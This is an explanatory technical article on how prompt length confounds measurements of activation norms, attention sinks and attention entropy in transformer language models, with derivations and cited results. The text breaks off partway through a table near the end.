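# How Prompt Length Affects Activation Norms and Attention Patterns in Transformers

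## What is measured, and how prompt length can affect it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and almost all current ones are transformers. To study how a model works, researchers record numbers from inside it while it processes a prompt, and they often compare these numbers across kinds of prompt, such as code, mathematics and conversation. Two common measurements are the size of the model's internal vectors and the spread of its attention. Both also vary with the amount of text the model has processed so far, and different kinds of prompt rarely have the same length. A difference between kinds can therefore come from the task, the length, or both.

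### Tokens, layers and the two measurements

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt of length $n$ has tokens at positions $i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$. This length counts every token the model processes, including the special token that often marks the start of a sequence and the markers that a chat template (the fixed format for a chat model's messages) puts around the user's words.

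For each token the model carries a vector from layer to layer. In GPT-2-small, an early model that serves as the running example for Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, the vector has 768 entries and there are 12 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{update}_i^{(\ell)}.$$

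Each layer adds an update to a running sum called the residual stream, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is its state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. In each update, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately.

The activation norm, $\lVert h_i^{(\ell)} \rVert$, is the Euclidean length of the state, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is a coarse summary because most current models rescale each state to a standard size before a layer uses it, so the next layer's computation depends far more on the state's direction than on its length (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity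 in seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole state, while those given only the norm stayed near chance. Two categories of prompt can therefore have equal norms but very different states, and a higher norm is not in itself evidence of more computation.

Attention works through several heads per layer. For every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The score $z_{ij}$ is the inner product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

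$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k=0}^{i} \exp(z_{ik})} \quad (j \le i), \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \quad (j > i).$$

The causal mask sets $a_{ij}$ to zero for $j > i$, so a token can't use anything that comes after it. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors at positions 0 through $i$, weighted by $a_{ij}$. The weights for each query add up to one, and the sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms. At position 0 the sum has only one term, so $a_{00} = 1$ for any text.

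Attention entropy measures how widely one query spreads its weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=0}^{i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}.$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one token receives all the attention and highest, at $\ln(i+1)$, when all visible tokens receive equal shares. An entropy of $H$ nats corresponds to even attention over $e^H$ tokens. A third quantity, the sink share, is the fraction of a query's attention that goes to the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a large share regardless of its content.

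### Code, chat and the problem of length

Suppose we compare code prompts of around 20 tokens each with conversations of about 400 tokens each, and the code prompts have the higher average activation norm. The model may process code in a special way, or any 20-token prompt might have given the same result.

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the norm indicates how intensely a model is reasoning. When they summed norms over the tokens of each response, the totals were two to three times larger on AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) than on two sets of school arithmetic problems. They attribute the gap to the longer reasoning chains that hard problems need. A sum over more tokens is larger even if the norm of each token stays the same, so the total cannot separate intense reasoning from long reasoning. Their argument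 also draws on a token-by-token comparison, in which norms were higher in responses with explicit reasoning than in those without it.

### Why text added at the end leaves earlier states unchanged

In a causal model, the state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 0 to $i$, so lengthening a prompt by appending text leaves every earlier state unchanged at every layer.

Pakniyat proves this, and Pustovit (2026) derives the same result in *Knowledge Packs* by the following induction over layers.

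1. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ comes from the token there and, in some models, from the index $i$. Later tokens play no part in it.
2. Assume that after some layer the states at positions 0 to $i$ do not depend on later tokens. Then neither do the queries, keys and values that the next layer computes at those positions.
3. The mask gives every later token a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax denominator for position $i$ runs only over tokens 0 to $i$. The attention output at $i$ is therefore unaffected as well.
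4. Rescaling, the feed-forward network and the addition to the residual stream all act on one position at a time, so they bring in nothing from later positions. The assumption holds for the next layer too, and so for all of them.

The same steps produce each query's attention weights, so entropy and sink share at position $i$, like the norm, do not depend on later text.

Position 0 attends only to itself, so later tokens cannot affect its state. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran eight prompts with the same start token through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In each model, the norm of the state at position 0 was the same for all eight prompts at every layer they measured.

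Programs that serve language models rely on the same property when they store the keys and values of text they have already processed and reuse them for a new request that begins with the same text. The *Automatic Prefix Caching* page in the documentation for vLLM, one such program, describes the technique as widely used and as leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Pustovit tested this equivalence by processing background facts on their own, storing the result and adding the question afterwards. On 700 questions, with two models, every answer matched the one produced by processing everything together. The test compared only the output text, so it would miss differences in the states too small to change a word, but the proof covers those.

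### Three routes for length

Let $m_i$ denote any of the measurements at position $i$. In a causal model, $m_i$ depends only on tokens 0 to $i$, so it does not depend on the total length $n$. Length can still affect a comparison between prompts in three ways.

First, longer prompts have positions that shorter ones lack. A 20-token prompt, for example, has no position 300. If norms or entropies drift along the sequence, the longer category includes values that have no counterpart in the shorter one.

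Prompt length also affects how much each token counts in a pooled statistic, the single number per prompt that most studies report. In a plain average, the first token has a weight of 1/20 in a 20-token prompt and 1/400 in a 400-token one. Ruscio and colleagues found that the norm at position 0 is about 14 times that of typical later tokens, so this difference in weight alone raises the average for the short code snippets above that for the long conversations. Zhang and colleagues sum the norms instead, which biases the result towards larger values for longer prompts. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the statistic, and assuming that longer prompts give larger values does not correct for it.

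The third route applies to studies that read the state at a single token, usually the last one in the prompt, instead of pooling. Aparin and Gaintseva, for example, built their concept directions from states at the last prompt token. Even when the template ends both prompts with the same marker, that token is at position 19 with 20 visible tokens in the short prompt, and at position 399 with 400 visible tokens in the long one.

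Two categories can still differ at the positions they share, because this argument applies only to one prompt and its extensions. Code and conversation contain different tokens from the first line on, and people who write long prompts may also open them differently. A difference between the categories at position 10 can come from the tokens up to that position but not from later ones, and this is the kind of difference researchers are looking for. A useful summary of a category is its position profile, the average of $m_i$ at each position. If two categories have the same profile but different pooled statistics, the difference comes from length.

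### Text added at the front

Adding text to the front of a prompt moves every original token to a later position and gives it more tokens to attend to, so all the states after the added text can change. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on the security of stored keys and values, explains that this is why two requests can share them only if the requests are identical from the first token.

Adding tokens before a prompt changes the attention weights between its original tokens, even with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects a score only through the distance between the two tokens. If 50 tokens are added in front of a prompt, the distances within it stay the same, and so do the first-layer scores between its original tokens. But the softmax denominator now contains 50 more terms, so every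 original weight shrinks. This changes the attention outputs, and with them the scores from the second layer on.

In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the last 16 tokens of each of 100 passages as queries and added increasing amounts of the preceding text, keeping the final 8,192 tokens the same at every length. In a 345-million-parameter model with full attention, mean attention entropy rose from 4.44 nats with about 8,000 tokens of context to 7.07 with about 64,000. Attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens would have the first entropy, and over nearly 1,200 tokens the second. The model was trained only on contexts of 8,192 tokens, so part of the rise may come from testing it on unfamiliar lengths, and shorter prompts may not show a change this large.

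Researchers often add front text to a study without noticing. Llama-3.1's chat template inserts its own system message, and Pustovit found that formatting the parts of a prompt separately can add a second start token. Llama models receive a start token automatically but Qwen models do not, so position 0 in Qwen holds the first token of the prompt itself. If a researcher enters code as raw text but passes conversations through the chat template, the template changes the front of the conversations only. Including a model's response raises the same issue, because the whole prompt is front text for the response's tokens. The response doesn't change the prompt's states, since it comes after them.

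### Exceptions

This argument depends on the causal mask, so it does not hold for bidirectional encoders such as BERT, in which every token attends to the entire text. In these models, the softmax denominator has $n$ terms at every position, and adding one word at the end can change all the states.

It can also fail in a causal model if some setting depends on the total length. YaRN is a method for stretching rotary encoding to texts longer than those in training, by slowing some of the rotations and rescaling attention. Hu and colleagues used a dynamic version that sets the scaling factor to $L/8192$ for a context of $L$ tokens. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raises the factor from 1 to 2, which changes rotations along the whole sequence, including at early positions. A factor fixed in advance avoids this problem. Another correction from the same work also avoids it, because it sharpens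 attention according to the query's own position, which doesn't depend on later text. Truncation can cause a simpler version of the problem. If a prompt exceeds the model's maximum context and the software drops tokens from the front, adding text at the end changes the start of what the model processes.

Padding errors come from the software rather than the model. Programs that process several prompts at once fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens, and a mask should exclude these from attention. In a common software library, leaving out the mask makes them count as real input. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated this mistake by placing 1 to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts and comparing the states with those from the unpadded prompts. The states shifted markedly in the two Llama-2 models and in two small Qwen models, while the Gemma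 models were resilient. The mistake is particularly problematic for comparisons between categories, because each prompt is padded to the length of the longest in its batch, so the category with the shortest prompts gets the most padding. Padding at the end cannot alter earlier states, but it still distorts an average that includes it, or a measurement of the "last" token that reads a padding token instead.

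Finally, rounding can break the causal property. Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026) showed this for one 8-bit number format in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*. In that format, blocks of 32 consecutive tokens share a scale, so a large value at position 55 can change how the value at position 32 is rounded, and therefore the output at position 47. With a context of about 32,000 tokens in Qwen3-4B, processing the full text and processing only its beginning gave different top predictions in 0.416% of cases. In the more common 16-bit format, the top predictions differed in 0.015% of cases, because a longer input changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In tests of the causal property on a real model, outputs should therefore agree within rounding error, and a larger gap may come from a padding or formatting mistake.

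## Attention to the first token at different positions

Later tokens give a smaller share of their attention to the sink, usually the first token, because each token divides a fixed total of attention among itself and all the tokens before it. Short prompts therefore tend to have a higher sink share than long ones, even when the model processes both in the same way.

### Why softmax attention produces a sink

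A head's attention weights for each query must add up to one, so the head has no direct way to switch off. Many heads have a narrow function that is relevant at only a few positions, but they must still distribute their full attention at all the others. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) argued in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models learn to put this surplus attention on the first few tokens because every later query can attend to them.

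Attention to the first token has little effect on the output because that token's value vector is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B this vector is much smaller than the value vectors of other tokens, so a head that gives the first token most of its weight adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector in the prompt.

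Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the first tokens matters. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while letting it attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When the model could attend to the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start, but their content made little difference.

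Gu and colleagues traced the sink to the requirement that attention weights add up to one. They trained models of about 60 million parameters and counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention, averaged over all queries. With softmax, 18.18% of heads were sink heads. With a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, 0.44% were. When they rescaled the sigmoid scores to add up to one during training, 30.24% were.

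For a sink to form, the first token's key must give a high score with almost any query. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. Early layers give the first token a massive activation, and after rescaling, its state is nearly the same vector whatever the token is. Its keys are therefore nearly constant too, and in sink heads the typical query lies closer to the first token's key than to other tokens' keys. The mechanism differs in GPT-2, where *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink largely to a learned constant that each head adds to every query. Setting this constant to zero drastically weakened the sink.

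### How the sink share falls with position

The sink share depends on how far the sink's score exceeds the other scores. A query at position $i$ sees the sink at position 0 and $i$ other tokens, including itself. Suppose that the other tokens all have the score $c$ and that the sink has the score $c+g$. The softmax then gives the sink

$$s(i) = \frac{e^{c+g}}{e^{c+g} + i\,e^{c}} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+i}.$$

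With $g = 6$, $e^g$ is about 403, and the sink share is about 0.95 at position 20, 0.67 at position 200 and 0.17 at position 2,000. The odds, $s/(1-s)$, equal $e^g/i$, so they halve each time the position doubles. A study that reads only the last token would measure a sink share of 0.96 for the 20-token code prompt and 0.50 for the 400-token conversation, even though $g$ is the same in both.

Real tokens do not all have the same score, but the formula still holds exactly if $g$ is defined as the sink's score minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{z_{ij}}$ over the other tokens. Because this is an average of exponentials, one token that matches the query very well can lower $g$ considerably. The formula does not determine whether $g$ stays constant along a text, so finding out requires measurement.

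Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens and measured how much attention the last token gave to the first, averaged over the heads in each layer. Outside the two lowest layers, the first token often received more than half, a much larger share than $g = 6$ would give at that position. The last token has $i = 4095$, so a head can give the first token more than half of its attention there only if $g$ is greater than $\ln 4095$, or about 8.3.

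| Gap $g$ | $s$ at position 20 | at 200 | at 2,000 | at 4,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 8.32 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If $g$ is about 8.3 at every position, the sink share changes little within a short prompt, but the total attention left for all the other tokens grows about tenfold, from about 0.005 at position 20 to 0.05 at position 200. A statistic that depends on this remainder can therefore vary strongly with position even where the sink share looks almost constant.

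The Llama-2-7B result is an average over heads, so it can hide large differences between them. Some heads may give the first token nearly all of their attention and others almost none. The result also covers only one position, so it cannot show whether $g$ was already 8.3 at position 20 or increased over the course of the text.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measured the same models at several text lengths. In an eight-layer softmax model with about a million parameters, the first token's average share of attention was 0.316 at 96 tokens, 0.239 at 192, 0.183 at 384 and 0.126 at 768. They describe this fall as mostly arithmetic, but argue that the sink is getting worse relative to an even split of attention. The first token's share is 30 times an even split at 96 tokens and 97 times at 768.

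That increase also follows from the formula. The ratio of the sink's share to an even split is $s(i)(i+1)$, which rises towards $e^g$ even if $g$ is constant. However, no constant gap fits these measurements. A $g$ of about 2.7 matches the result at 96 tokens but would give only 0.08 at 768. The heads may have different gaps, which could explain the mismatch because those with a large $g$ lose little of their share over such lengths. The model had also trained only on 96-token texts, so its scores may have changed on longer ones.

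The number of heads that pass a fixed threshold for sink heads also depends on prompt length. If a sink head is one that gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, then by the formula a head with $g = 3$ qualifies only in prompts of up to about 140 tokens, and a head with $g = 6$ only up to about 2,800. Gu and colleagues saw the count fall with length on 100 sequences, more steeply for stricter thresholds. They therefore advise fixing the length, and used 64 tokens in their own training experiments. They also found that the count varied negligibly across the 17 text domains of the Pile, a large training corpus.

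### Which token becomes the sink

If the sink is usually at position 0, it could depend on either the position or the start token that many models put there. Ruscio and colleagues distinguished these possibilities using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. For each position, they averaged the attention it received from itself and later tokens, and took the value from the strongest head in a layer.

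Moving the start token to position 8 moved the sink there too. Position 8 received 0.92 of the attention in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B, but position 0 still received 0.59 in Llama, so the sink did not move completely. (The two Llama figures can add up to more than one because they average over different queries and may come from different heads.) When a random uncommon token replaced the start token, position 0 received less than 0.05 in Llama. The Mistral result is less clear because position 0 received less than 0.40 with the random token but only 0.27 with the usual start token.

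Other experiments suggest that almost any token can serve as a sink if it comes first. Gu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sequences of random tokens, and 91% of its heads were still sink heads, compared with 99% on natural text. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98% of the items developed a massive activation in each model. These studies used different models and measures than Ruscio and colleagues did, so they do not directly contradict the result for Llama-3.2-1B, but they make it risky to generalise from it.

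Training may explain part of the disagreement. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a start token fixed at position 0. With the fixed token, 90.84% of heads were sink heads. When they removed the token at test time, only 0.05% were, and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whichever token came first, and 65.15% of its heads were sink heads. Leaving out the start token can therefore remove the sink in one model and barely affect it in another.

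Gu and colleagues found no sink heads in the Llama and Mistral models when the text was a single token repeated. Every copy has the same state as the first, so all receive the same score. This makes $g$ zero, and the first token's share falls to $1/(i+1)$, the same as every other token's.

In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no start token, the strongest head gave position 0 a 1.00 share of its attention, rounded to two decimals. The sink in this model is the prompt's own first token, and its identity affects what later positions receive. Ruscio and colleagues built 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded the output of sink-reading heads at position 64. The first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the output in two heads of layer 5, and 17% in a third. Ruscio and colleagues could not estimate this reliably for the deeper layers.

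This matters for comparisons between tasks. If most code prompts begin with "import" and most conversations with "Hi", these heads will produce different outputs for the two categories at every later position, even if the prompts have equal lengths. Placing the same token before every prompt removes this difference.

### How much attention scores depend on absolute position

The sink share changes with position even when the scores do not. Ruscio and colleagues also measured how much the scores depend on absolute position. To set aside the effect of distance, which rotary encoding builds in, they first fitted each head's scores with a separate constant for every distance $i-j$. They then added $i$ and $j$ as predictors and measured the increase in $R^2$, the fraction of the variance that the fit explains.

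| Position of the query | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Position matters most early in a prompt, and short prompts consist mostly of early positions. All the tokens of a 20-token prompt come before position 25, compared with about 6% of those in a 400-token prompt. The effect also appears to depend little on content. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the average over all positions was 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens.

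Ruscio and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the causal mask. Moving from position 1 to position 2 adds one term to a softmax denominator with two, while moving from position 200 to 201 adds one term to 201. A head's denominator doesn't change that head's own scores, but it affects the head's output and therefore the scores in later layers. When they removed the mask from Llama-3.2-3B, which gave every query the same number of terms, the value for the first five positions fell from 0.296 to 0.114. This is only a rough estimate of the mask's contribution, since the model was trained with the mask and its internal states change without it. Much of what remained came from the start token, and replacing its embedding with that of a random token removed 40% of the remainder.

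The steep decline may also partly reflect how often the sink is the key. Position 0 is the key in 5 of the 15 possible pairs for queries at positions 0 to 4, but in fewer than 1 in 200 for queries from position 200 onwards. Unless the sampling of pairs compensates for this, a sink with an unusually high score will contribute far more variance at the start of the text. The values are therefore a good guide to where absolute position matters for the scores as a whole, but they do not show that each score changes a hundred times faster at the start.

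### Why sinks help, and how training length affects them

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Because attention averages information across tokens, the tokens' states can become too similar to tell apart after many layers. Heads that attend to a token with a small value vector leave the states almost unchanged, which slows the mixing. The researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. The change spread much more widely when the prompt had no start token.

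Their mathematical bound on this spread grows with depth and context length, so they expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the proportion of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the start token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters at different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens. Sinks hardly formed with a context of 128 tokens and were much more common with longer contexts, until the effect levelled off.

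Sun and colleagues found a different pattern in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Maximum context length had little effect in the range they tested: the proportion of sink heads was 42.1% at 256 tokens, 46.3% at 1,024 and 46.0% at 4,096. But when they excluded the first 1,024 positions from the training loss, the proportion fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and excluding the first 2,048 reduced it to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from nearby text, since attention to the first token reduces the influence of distant tokens.

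The two sets of measurements are compatible, because Barbero and colleagues saw the largest change from a context of 128 tokens, which is shorter than any that Sun and colleagues tried. The explanations are harder to reconcile. If sinks mainly protected long texts from over-mixing, training only on predictions late in a long text should not have made the sinks nearly disappear. But Sun and colleagues changed which predictions counted toward the training loss, not how much text the model could see, and a model trained like this may learn other ways to limit mixing.

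Rizwan and colleagues provide further evidence that the training objective matters. Their small model had an average sink share of 0.316 when the loss covered every position and 0.049 when it covered only the answer to a question at the end. Accuracy on the question was about the same in both cases, but low, at 32.0% and 33.3%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the sink share varied widely across the three runs with the full loss (0.455, 0.089 and 0.405).

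### Architectures that weaken the sink

If the sink exists because a head cannot switch off, then a model with an explicit off switch should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output $y_i$ by a gate:

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W).$$

Here $x_i$ is the rescaled state at position $i$, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so each entry of the output is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% when averaged over layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the company behind Qwen has since adopted the design in Qwen3-Next.

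The gate acts after the softmax, so it does not change the attention weights directly. These weights change because the model is trained with the gate in place. Kim and colleagues found that the gate also shrinks the training signal that reaches the first token's value vector.

Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in their own models. Without a gate, 46.0% of heads were sink heads. A separate gate for each head, computed from the current state, reduced this to 6.4%, and a gate for each entry of the output reduced it to 4.5%. A single gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 31.2%, and gates that did not depend on the input left it above 40%. Heads therefore lose their sinks when each can reduce its own output according to the context.

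GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, uses a learned sink logit instead. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the mechanism. Each head has a learned number $b$ that enters the softmax as if it were the score of an additional token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{e^{b} + \sum_{k=0}^{i}\exp(z_{ik})}.$$

The model then discards $b$'s share of the attention without rescaling the other weights, so a head can give almost no attention to any real token. MiMo-V2-Flash has the same kind of term, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

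Attention weights still depend on position when a model has a learned sink logit $b$. If $b$ exceeds the scores of the real tokens by $g$, the discarded share is $e^g/(e^g + i + 1)$, which falls with position almost exactly as an ordinary sink share does. The weights on real tokens add up to less than one, and their total rises with position. Position therefore still affects comparisons of these weights across prompts of different lengths, and the results also depend on whether the researcher rescales the weights to add up to one.

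*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS also still has sinks at the first token, mainly in the middle layers. The suggested reason is that the learned logit has no value vector, so it cannot replace a sink that also adds a constant vector to the output. Gu and colleagues' results make this hypothesis less certain. In their small models, a learned key with a value vector fixed at zero attracted the sink in 73% of heads and left none at the first token.

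The strength of the sink in GPT-OSS also rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because some layers use a sliding window, in which a query can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the oldest token in such a window does not become the sink. In these layers, the sink share at position 0 drops to zero once the window moves past it, rather than declining smoothly. An average over all layers combines this drop with the pattern in the other layers.

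### Very long contexts

By the formula, a sink needs $g$ to be about 13.8 to receive half of the attention after a million tokens. With $g = 8.3$, it would receive only 0.4%. It is not known which value is closer to the truth. Rizwan and colleagues point out that sink measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens, while Kimi K3, which accepts a million tokens, came with benchmark scores but no sink measurements.

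Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have a sink share as defined here. These layers use softmax attention with a gate. The other 69 have no sink share because they use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size summary along the text and has no softmax weights.

Rizwan and colleagues tested small versions of these designs, but only up to 768 tokens. At 96 tokens, adding a gate reduced the average sink share from 0.316 to 0.261, a drop much smaller than the variation between training runs. They call the result inconclusive and suggest that training was too short for the gates to learn to close. Their average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues.

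## Why attention entropy rises with the number of visible tokens

A query's attention entropy usually rises with its position, because later tokens have more tokens to attend to. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the entropy by its maximum. This correction fails for heads with an attention sink, whose entropy can rise faster than the maximum. It also makes entropy appear to fall with length in heads where it is constant.

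### Upper and lower limits

The maximum entropy at position $i$ is $\ln(i+1)$, which is 3.04 nats at position 20, 5.30 at position 200 and 7.60 at position 2,000. Each doubling of the number of visible tokens raises this maximum by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

Entropy also has a minimum if the head's scores stay within fixed limits, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, prove. Take the last token of a prompt of length $n$, and suppose that its scores $z_0, \dots, z_{n-1}$ all lie between $-B$ and $B$. The logarithm of each attention weight is $\ln a_j = z_j - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

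$$H = \ln \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \sum_{j} a_j z_j.$$

Each of the $n$ terms in the first sum is at least $e^{-B}$, so its logarithm is at least $\ln n - B$. The second sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it is at most $B$. Therefore

$$H \ge \ln n - 2B.$$

This bound grows without limit as the prompt gets longer, however large $B$ is. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so $\delta$, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, can replace $2B$. With $\delta = 6$, the bound is below zero for prompts of up to 403 tokens, so it gives no information about them. At 2,000 tokens it is 1.6 nats.

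Han and colleagues also measured attention entropy in Llama-2 and found that it kept rising with context length, roughly in line with the logarithm.

### Why softmax must disperse, and how heads delay it

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a similar result for individual weights. If the scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so no token can keep a fixed share of the attention as $n$ grows, an effect they call dispersion.

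Their main theorem extends the result to whole transformers. It assumes that the vocabulary is finite, that the feed-forward layers compute continuous functions, and that each head divides its scores by a fixed, non-zero temperature and applies a softmax over all the visible tokens. Under these assumptions, for any threshold above zero, every attention weight falls below it once the input is long enough.

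The proof shows that the attention scores have bounds that do not depend on prompt length. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors, which fit in a bounded region. A continuous feed-forward layer maps a closed, bounded region to another one. Attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies within their convex hull. The queries and keys, and therefore their inner products, stay bounded in every layer.

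Rotary encoding does not change this, because rotating a vector preserves its length. But with a sliding window, a head no longer sees all the earlier tokens, as the argument assumes. ALiBi is a position encoding that subtracts from each score an amount proportional to distance. This removes the lower limit on the scores, so entropy can level off.

By the theorem, a head can give one token half of its attention only while $n$ is below about $e^{\delta}$, so a head with a large $\delta$ can stay focused over a long context. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ while two Gemma models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, with an average of 5.69. A head with the largest value could keep half of its attention on one token up to about 2.6 million tokens, but a head with the average value could do so only up to about 300. If the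 last token of the file has the average $\delta$, its attention entropy is at least 2.6 nats. So some heads in this model can avoid dispersion at any ordinary length, but a typical head cannot avoid it even within one long file. The average in Gemma 7B was similar, at 5.82, but the largest value was 32.74.

Training puts little pressure on heads to develop a $\delta$ much larger than they need. Veličković and colleagues point out that a large $\delta$ requires large model weights, and that once attention is sharp enough, the training signal for lowering the other scores may vanish. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread towards an even distribution as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

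### Entropy in a head with a sink

A sink keeps entropy low early in a text, and its effect weakens as the sink share $s$ falls. To see how, write the weights on the other tokens as $(1-s)q_j$, where the $q_j$ add up to one. The entropy is then

$$H = -s \ln s - \sum_j (1-s)q_j\,\bigl[\ln(1-s) + \ln q_j\bigr].$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $h(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$ is the entropy of the choice between the sink and everything else, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of attention among the other tokens. The first part is never more than $\ln 2$, while $H_{\text{rest}}$ can be as high as $\ln i$.

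Suppose the sink's score exceeds all the others by a constant gap of $g = 6$, and the other tokens share the remaining attention evenly. The sink share from the softmax formula then gives the following entropy.

| Position $i$ | Sink share $s$ | $h(s)$ | $(1-s)H_{\text{rest}}$ | Entropy $H$ | Maximum $\ln(i+1)$ | $H/\ln(i+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 3.04 | 0.11 |
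| 200 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.76 | 2.39 | 5.30 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 6.33 | 6.78 | 7.60 | 0.89 |

Entropy is about seven times higher at position 200 than at position 20, even though the head treats every token after the first the same way.

Between positions 200 and 2,000, entropy rises by 4.39 nats and its maximum by only 2.30. As the sink loses its share, attention moves from a single token to many, which adds to the effect of having more tokens. Differentiating the formula for this example gives the rate of increase:

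$$\frac{dH}{d\ln i} = (1-s)(1+gs).$$

The maximum entropy rises at a rate of about 1 on the same scale, so entropy rises faster than its maximum when $s$ is below $1 - 1/g$. With $g = 6$, this happens from about position 81 onwards.

A stronger sink delays the rise but does not prevent it. With $g = 8.32$, the sink share barely changes between positions 20 and 200, but entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.43 nats.

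Real heads spread the remaining attention unevenly. If most of it goes to a few recent tokens, $H_{\text{rest}}$ is small and may not grow much, so entropy rises less. Reporting $s$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately distinguishes a weaker sink from wider attention among the other tokens.

### Dividing by the maximum

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, use $H/\ln(i+1)$ as their main measure and state that the division removes the mechanical growth of entropy with context. This holds for a head whose entropy is a constant fraction of its maximum, such as one that attends evenly to everything. Other heads behave differently:

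| Head | $H$ at position 20 | $H$ at 200 | $H/\ln(i+1)$ at 20 | $H/\ln(i+1)$ at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink with $g = 6$, even remainder | 0.33 | 2.39 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
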